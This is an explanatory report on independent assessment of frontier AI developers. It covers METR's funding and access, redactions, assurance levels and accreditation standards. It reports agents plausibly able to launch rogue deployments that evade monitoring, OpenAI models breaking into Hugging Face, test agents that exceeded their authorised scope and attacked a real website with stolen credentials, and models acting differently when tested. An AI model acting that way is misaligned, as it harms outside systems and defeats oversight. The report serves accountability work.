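METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report.

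Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is less strict. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows paid evaluations and donations from developers' employees if Transluce discloses them. It received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

But METR does rely on developers. They give it what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Companies normally charge for this use by the token, a small piece of text. Developers also control METR's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices, on the company's equipment, in October 2026. Anthropic can require METR to remove confidential material before publishing.

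### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. He named METR as an example and compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) gives a four-part argument that METR is not.

- **Social ties:** METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.
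- **Size:** METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing.
- **Money:** Free tokens are worth cash. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which was using money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.
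- **Power:** Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. A bank can't remove its government supervisor.

Gyges is right about power, and the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading. The point about size is also strong, since six people can examine only a small part of a company like Anthropic. The evidence about money is weaker, because it shows that METR and Anthropic share some funders but not that any funder has tried to influence a finding.

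The best reply is that METR can be useful without being a regulator, if it publishes evidence and says so when it disagrees. In November 2026, two months after Gyges wrote, METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this.

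In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits before there are settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants the evidence to be public so that nobody has to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. If readers could check the evidence themselves, METR's friendships would matter much less.

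At the moment, readers often can't check an assessor's judgements against the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. This is much better than redaction without disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR has also broadly agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings so far, perhaps because they were right, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR told the public that Anthropic's risk was unacceptable.

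So METR is a useful critic with little power. Anyone who relies on its judgements should take its published objections seriously, and give less weight to its agreement when the supporting evidence is secret.

### Remedies

**A pooled fund** would separate an assessor's income from the developer it assesses. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimated each company's contribution at about $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society.

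Paying assessors from a fund that developers contribute to is a good idea, but the developers should not control the budget. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund. If payments were voluntary, a developer could threaten to leave after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The contributions may also be too small compared with Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture, which averages at least $200 million a year.

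Independent assignment matters as much as independent payment. If developers could still choose among assessors paid by the fund, lenient ones would still get more work. A public body should instead shortlist assessors with the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest, and then choose one at random. Without the shortlist, a lottery could assign a cybersecurity firm to judge a biology test. The developer could object for stated reasons, such as a security risk, but the public body would decide. If only one assessor was suitable, the public body would have to appoint it directly. It should publish its reasons, because a government can also favour an assessor for political convenience.

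**Fixed terms** can set a maximum or a minimum length for an assessor's appointment. Koivula and Tlaie want a maximum, with assessors rotating after a set period, as auditors of listed companies must in the United Kingdom. This limits how close an assessor and a developer can become. But Gujarat's old system failed despite a three-year limit, because auditors still needed other plants to hire them. Rotation also means that each new assessor has to learn a complicated company from scratch. A guaranteed minimum term would help more, because the developer could not dismiss an assessor in the middle of a dispute. Three years of guaranteed access with no renewal would be a reasonable starting point.

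**Equity bans** are worthwhile because a shareholder can lose money by publishing an honest finding. They are harder to write than they look because many skilled assessors used to work for developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Assessors who still hold shares in a former employer should not help assess it until they have sold them.

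An investment from a competitor of the company being assessed could also bias an assessor, by making it too harsh. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, because it requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in an evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling one.

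**Cooling-off periods** limit movement between assessors and developers. This movement is common. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the head of one evaluation group as a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to state whether their staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

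A four-year ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. The American heart associations have a more practical rule for medical guidelines: experts with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. AI assessors could apply the same rule to a developer's recent employees. It is easier to avoid discussing a job with the developer during an assessment, so anyone who starts doing so should leave the assessment at once. Barring assessors from joining the developer for a year afterwards would also reduce their incentive to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired.

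**Disclosure** takes little effort and should be routine, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Readers who learn that an assessor gets a third of its income from a developer's employees still don't know how much to discount its findings. Disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it, such as by removing a conflicted person or hiring a second assessor. It also lets outsiders criticise the arrangement, as Gyges did with METR's own statement about social ties.

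None of these remedies would stop a developer from giving a critical assessor less access next time. Bak-Coleman lists this among the gaps in AEF-1. Preventing this would probably require a legal right to access, or a contract that the developer cannot end because of a finding.

### Questions to ask about any engagement

A relying party should be able to get answers to these questions without seeing any confidential evidence:

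1. Who chose the assessor, and could the developer have rejected it for being too strict?
2. Who pays, and did they fix the fee before the work began? Is it enough to pay for the tests that the report describes?
3. What other business does the assessor have with the developer or its competitors? The answer should include amounts, and it should count free tokens and computing time.
4. Who can end the engagement or the assessor's access, and for what reasons?
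5. Do the assessor, its staff, their close relatives or its major donors have a financial stake in the developer or a competitor?
6. Who on the team worked for the developer in the past four years, or discussed a job there during the assessment? What part did they play in the conclusion?
7. Does anyone independent repeat a sample of the work, and who picks the sample?
8. Has the assessor ever published a finding that the developer disputed, and did it keep its access afterwards?

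## What the assessor may see and what it may publish

An independent assessor with skilled staff can still reach the wrong answer if the developer shows it very little. Even when its answer is right, it may be unable to explain it publicly, because the developer decides which evidence it may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers and assessors usually settle these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

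### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. The level is higher when the auditor sees more for itself and relies less on what the company tells it.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
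| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions | The full range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | The same range, with materially significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

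An auditor needs more than access to the model. Brundage and colleagues also list training processes, governance records, interviews with staff, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. For example, testing a model would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors.

Audits also go out of date. Developers change their models and the software around them so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing settings.

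Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations do this sort of work and would benefit from more of it. But the paper acknowledges that until somebody makes the highest level of audit work, anyone relying on an audit has to accept some chance that the developer has seriously deceived its auditor.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Like the summary on the California official's desk, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks of internal use rather than those of products on sale.

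Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR also used its own tests, published research, and the findings of a red team (a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking a system) that had worked inside Anthropic.

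METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report that followed. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. This was progress, because under some earlier arrangements METR had needed a company's approval to publish at all.

METR judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It also judged that the agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

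The weakest part of the arrangement was that any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading an alarming private report about itself, the public would have seen a report on the other four, with no sign that the worst case was missing. Nothing suggests that this happened, but nobody outside could tell if it had.

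METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected only to redactions that it thought especially important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies.

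Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger problem for a relying party. A legislator could use the pilot to decide whether internal AI use needs regulation, but a customer couldn't use it to choose between Google and OpenAI. The official couldn't use it to check whether one company's "very low" is right either, because its finding covers four companies together.

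### Assessors who work inside the developer

METR's pilot still relied heavily on what each company chose to hand over. An embedded evaluator can look for things that nobody thought to mention.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. But a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face at a much earlier stage, so testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the break-in. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest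 in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument well.

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment in September 2026, when he proposed embedded evaluators. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

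春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the METR team could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic had no veto over METR's risk analysis, but it could require redactions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

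METR has proposed what assessors should do with such access. To judge the risk of losing control of AI, METR would examine three things inside a developer:

- **Alignment:** what the developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may have hidden signs of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

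The third matters because a company whose research is speeding up has less time to prepare for each more dangerous model.

### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

METR's first large study of acceleration at a single company ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

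*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits. Anthropic announced employee-like access only two weeks before the study ended.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it. It based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, growth on this index had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

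The short version that the public heard left out most of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) began with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a reasonable summary, but a reader could easily take it to cover all of the company's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, rather than all of them.

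Brinsa also gives the best example of what METR gained from its access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a figure above two was plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

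Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most people would take it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private version could have pointed this out.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR saw the evidence but could publish only some of it. The most informative material that Anthropic redacted included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to redact it, because speeding up competitors would work against the report's purpose of reducing risk.

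METR deals with this problem by putting a redaction statement at the top of each report. A useful statement explains what power the developer had over the text, whether it used that power, what kind of material it removed, and whether the conclusions depend on that material. METR's recent statements differ on all four points.

| Document | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
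| Pilot with four companies | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | There were no important redactions except where noted |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's automated-research chapter, November | Redact non-public information | The review describes every redaction that mattered to the conclusions |
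| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and a table lists what METR could and could not discuss |

The October review had the most restrictive terms of the four, even though Anthropic removed nothing from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. They had agreed to those terms before the October announcement. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less secret material to remove. By contrast, the acceleration assessment has heavy redactions partly because METR saw so much. A relying party who judges assessors by counting redactions will therefore tend to favour those who saw very little.

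Even with a good redaction statement, readers have to place a lot of trust in the assessor. The assessor decides which redactions are important, and its wish to keep working with the company may affect its judgement. In the pilot, METR accepted the removal of several interesting supporting details without mentioning them individually, because it didn't think they mattered enough. In the acceleration assessment, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

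A redaction statement also covers only what the assessor saw and then could not publish. Partway through the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the change, as it should have, because readers would not otherwise have known that the check was planned. A short redaction statement also doesn't prove that the developer was open. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but Anthropic's underlying report relied substantially on evidence that the company had not made public.

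The assessor's interpretation is the hardest thing to take on trust. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. A second opinion would be most useful in such cases, but outsiders can't give one without seeing the evidence.

They have tried anyway. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. His argument is that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and this extra power deserves some of the credit. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

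(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula. The measures that Anthropic redacted might help settle the disagreement, but for now the public can only compare the arguments.

### When private evidence supports a public conclusion

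Buck Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor publishes a conclusion that depends on facts it doesn't state. He doesn't mean this as a criticism and expects to choose a gentler name. Readers of such a conclusion must trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty. If METR reports a test score of 62%, for example, readers must trust that it isn't lying, but they can decide for themselves what the score implies. They can't do that if METR says only that private facts make the risk look low.

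Assessors should state as many plain facts as they can, even when they can't share the documents behind them. Cryptographic proof may eventually confirm some hidden facts without revealing them, but it won't show how to interpret an ambiguous one. Someone other than the assessor has to see the evidence to judge that.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which the auditor publishes a summary or redacted version and gives the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would suit the California official well, though the law would have to change before the official's office could receive full reports. Anthropic redacted the acceleration study because competitors might learn from it, and SB 53 already requires the office to restrict who sees the summaries it receives. The office would need secure storage and somebody able to understand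 a full report, but it wouldn't have to publish any secrets.

METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and it holds mock interviews to train them for awkward questions. This discipline helps persuade companies to share their secrets, but it also means that the official is unlikely to learn informally about a fact Anthropic has redacted. An assessor should therefore negotiate its publication rights before it starts work.

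### When the developer refuses access

If a developer refuses to show the assessor anything useful, the assessor can give the developer a bad score or make its best guess from public information. Shlegeris explains why both options are unsatisfactory.

An assessor that gives the same guessed rating to every developer that won't cooperate rewards those with the weakest security. Suppose it rates security from 0 to 10 and guesses 6 for any developer that refuses. A developer that deserves a 3 will refuse and receive a 6, while one that deserves an 8 will cooperate.

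The assessor could instead give a 0 to every developer that refuses. This would give developers a strong incentive to cooperate, but the scores would no longer be honest estimates. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers using public information, had this problem when it gave Google a poor initial rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said this made the ratings less credible or useful. Shlegeris thinks companies can discredit harsh scores most easily among their own employees and others with inside knowledge, because those people can see when a company deserves a higher score.

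The best guess should at least take the refusal into account. If developers with good security usually cooperate, then refusing is evidence of bad security, and the guess should be lower than 6. It might fall to 4 in the example. A developer that deserves a 5 would then do better by cooperating, which would lower the average among those still refusing. In theory this could continue until only the worst refused, but it won't go that far in practice because a developer with excellent security may refuse for fear of leaks. Lowering the guess still reduces the reward for secrecy, without requiring the assessor to score every refuser as if its security were terrible.

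Better still, the assessor could publish two results: its honest estimate of the risk, and a separate grade for how much evidence the developer let it see. A government buyer could then refuse to deal with any company whose evidence grade was too low, whatever the risk estimate. The buyer's rules would press the developer to share evidence, and the assessor would remain free to say what it believes.

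None of these methods works if refusals stay secret. METR's pilot allowed participants to withdraw without public disclosure, and METR warns its staff that even confirming that they lack access to something can reveal confidential information. Anyone commissioning an assessment should insist on the right to publish a list of what the assessor asked for and didn't get, including any checks that the developer cancelled.

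### The assessor as a security risk

Developers have legitimate reasons to worry about giving assessors access. In July 2026, two outside tests of AI models' hacking abilities went wrong and affected systems beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) described both incidents in August.

On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute began a set of tests in which it asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would, and turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services. The rest involved another developer's models.

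The agents had instructions on which networks they could attack, but no explicit rules for using the open internet. The institute thinks the lack of such rules may have contributed to the problem. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after the institute discovered it.

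The other incident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but its staff had misconfigured the test environment. The invented name of a target happened to match a real website. A model mistook the website for part of the exercise, attacked it, and found and used credentials for it. By the time OpenAI wrote about the case, Irregular had paused the tests and notified those affected. Its audit was continuing, but it hadn't identified any damage beyond the site's own data.

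These incidents show that an assessor of dangerous abilities needs the same containment as a developer, and perhaps more, since it often tests models with their safeguards turned off. The assessors may not have been unusually careless, since OpenAI's own test environment had also failed in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, monitors the models, and decides when a test must stop. A contract should specify all of these, along with a deadline for reporting incidents. Six days is too long to wait if a model may have affected outsiders' systems.

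Assessors also hold secrets that other people want. METR's pilot gave it confidential information from four competing companies, which makes it an obvious target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and run up substantial charges with it. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

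METR restricts what each employee knows so that a breach or an indiscreet remark does less damage. It has six levels of confidentiality, gives each secret model an animal codename, and allows only the people evaluating a model to see its output. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. This type of audit doesn't test whether the controls keep working over the following months.

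The right response to incidents like these depends on what the assessor is doing, but a developer could use them as an excuse to restrict all access. Tests that involve live attacks need strong isolation, and the developer is entitled to insist on it. Interviewing staff or reading monitoring records cannot cause an accidental attack on a website. The risk there is a leak, which the developer can reduce by letting only a few named people read the most sensitive documents, on its own premises.

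## Accrediting assessors and inspecting their work

METR's security certificate is only as reliable as the auditor who issued it, and most readers know nothing about that auditor. Older industries deal with this problem through accreditation. A standards body writes down what a competent assessor should do, an accreditation body checks assessors against that standard, and the accredited assessors then certify companies.

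### Who checks the last link

Anthropic already holds a certificate from one such chain. In January 2025 it announced that Schellman, an American audit firm, had certified that its management of AI met the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman.

Other accreditation bodies check the Board. Under an arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum, accreditation bodies from different countries send teams to evaluate one another, and then accept certificates from the certifiers that the others have accredited. Each body has a reason to be strict, because one careless member makes everyone's certificates less valuable, but also a reason to be lenient, because it will be evaluated in turn. European Union countries add some public control by each appointing a single national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete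 for business, so the chain of oversight there ends with a government.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found in November that no criteria or institutions existed for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to do this.

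Having evaluators check each other would be a poor way to begin, because there are so few qualified ones. Many of them know each other and the developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that they could become a "monoculture" with the same ideas about which risks matter. Two groups with the same ideas could inspect each other honestly and still miss the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate body to approve evaluators and would bar it from doing evaluations itself. This body could be a nonprofit rather than a government agency. ABET, a nonprofit, has long accredited American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and an appeals procedure.

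### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the rules for firms like Schellman by adding AI-specific requirements to an older standard for all bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate.

The final draft from ISO is stricter about conflicts of interest than Anthropic's own test for embedded evaluators. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits under any name. It can point out a weakness but can't recommend a particular fix.

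The draft also requires the certifier to define what its staff must know about AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business. No single auditor needs all of this knowledge, as long as the audit team has it between them. But the certifier decides how deep the knowledge must be, so the strength of this requirement depends largely on whether the accreditation body challenges a low standard.

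The certificate covers a management system, which ISO defines as the connected parts of an organisation that set its AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. An auditor can confirm that a developer assesses risks on schedule, records the results and gives someone responsibility for acting on them. None of this requires anyone to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a developer could do it all and still build a model that helps people make weapons.

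Two details show how far the draft is from a safety test. It bases the initial length of an audit on the number of people involved in the client's AI work, so before any adjustments, a bank with a large chatbot department could get a longer audit than a small laboratory training a far more capable model. The draft also requires certifiers to carry insurance. According to a note, this covers damage that results when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, and is not product liability insurance.

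Anthropic had already announced its certificate when it began running contractors' conversations without its biological-weapons filters. The certificate may still have been accurate, because a company with a sound system for managing risk can make a serious mistake. A customer can reasonably take such a certificate as a sign of orderly management.

### A certified factory and fraudulent implants

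A client can also deceive a certifier that follows its procedure. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed an approved body to certify its quality system and examine its design documents, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. The documents specified medical silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

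TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested during those years. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

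The Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records, but did have to act on evidence that a product might not comply. French appeal judges later found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent. But its routine checks depended on documents and visits that PIP could prepare for.

The woman who brought the European case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. An AI assessor can similarly test a developer's claim that a filter checks every conversation, by comparing the number of conversations with the number of checks in the filter's logs. In Anthropic's case, if contractors' conversations had been counted, there would have been many millions fewer checks than conversations.

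EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. An AI assessor could copy this by testing the model through an ordinary customer account, in case the developer gave the assessor a different version.

### Standards for people who test models

Some newer documents come closer to what an AI assessor does. None of them yet has an accreditation body behind it.

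**AEF-1** is the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist and dates it to December 2025. AEF-1 mainly covers the terms on which an evaluator works, such as its independence and access, and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. For example, Kalkar and colleagues report that people must stay out of an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the company.

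Bak-Coleman tests AEF-1's rules with an invented case. The co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of their father, who is the company's main investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. Whether the rule on shares covers his case depends partly on whether "immediate family" includes a sister. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

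AEF-1 is voluntary and still in its first version. Evaluators had a large part in writing it. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR has contributed to. Professions often write their own first standards, and this one gives outsiders something definite to criticise. But a statement that an evaluation "meets AEF-1" is currently the evaluator's own claim, so a commissioner should ask for the completed checklist and put its main promises in the contract.

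**The International Network's guide** is about method. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and the United Kingdom. In July 2026 it completed its first such guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. Much of its advice is practical:

- Evaluators should refine their instructions to the model on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. As a rule of thumb, they should keep 20–30% of the questions for the final score. Otherwise they may end up measuring how well they have tuned the test.
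- If another AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of the grades.
- Evaluators should keep full logs and read some of them, looking for cheating or signs that the model knew it was being tested.

This is good advice, but it covers only automatically graded tests that already exist, and mostly tests of what a model can do. The guide leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. The official's problem is agents working inside a company, so the guide doesn't cover the most relevant tests. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two assessors could follow it fully, get the same score and disagree about the risk.

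The guide has no enforcement system. It also doesn't specify which steps a small evaluator should prioritise if it lacks the resources for all of them. AISI, the British government's institute, points to a French paper on that question, which recommends starting with whatever matters most to the decision at hand.

**The UK government's roadmap** for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, covers three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting whole firms. The government preferred to start with the professionals, largely because the technical standards needed for the other two were not ready. It also planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap does not include a register of qualified assessors for buyers to choose from.

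### Would accreditation freeze immature methods?

The British government has good reason to hesitate. An accreditation body needs a standard to check assessors against, but the methods of AI assessment change every few months. If the body approved today's tests, assessors would have a reason to keep running them after models had learned to recognise them, and someone with a better test might have to wait years for approval. Developers could also train their models to do well on the approved tests, and the certificate would reassure buyers even though the test behind it was obsolete.

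An accreditation body can avoid much of this by checking whether an assessor is competent without telling it which method to use. It can examine how the assessor plans a test, records changes and handles surprising results. It can also test the assessor on cases with known answers. Laboratories already have a version of this, called flexible-scope accreditation, which lets them change methods within an agreed field without a new approval each time.

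Kalkar and colleagues would introduce accreditation in stages. For now, an accreditation body would check an assessor's technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality control. It would require validated methods only once they exist. Approval would cover a stated kind of work, so an assessor approved to judge AI classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to judge an AI's hacking ability. NIST, the American standards agency, has likewise outlined a standard for AI testing that gives a general framework rather than detailed instructions, because the methods are changing so fast.

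This is a good reply to the claim that accreditation must freeze methods, but as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, an assessor can apply a method correctly when the method can't support the conclusion. For example, a skilled team could run a test flawlessly on a model that detects the test and might behave differently outside it. American nuclear regulators address this problem by comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data, but nobody has equivalent data on AI catastrophes.

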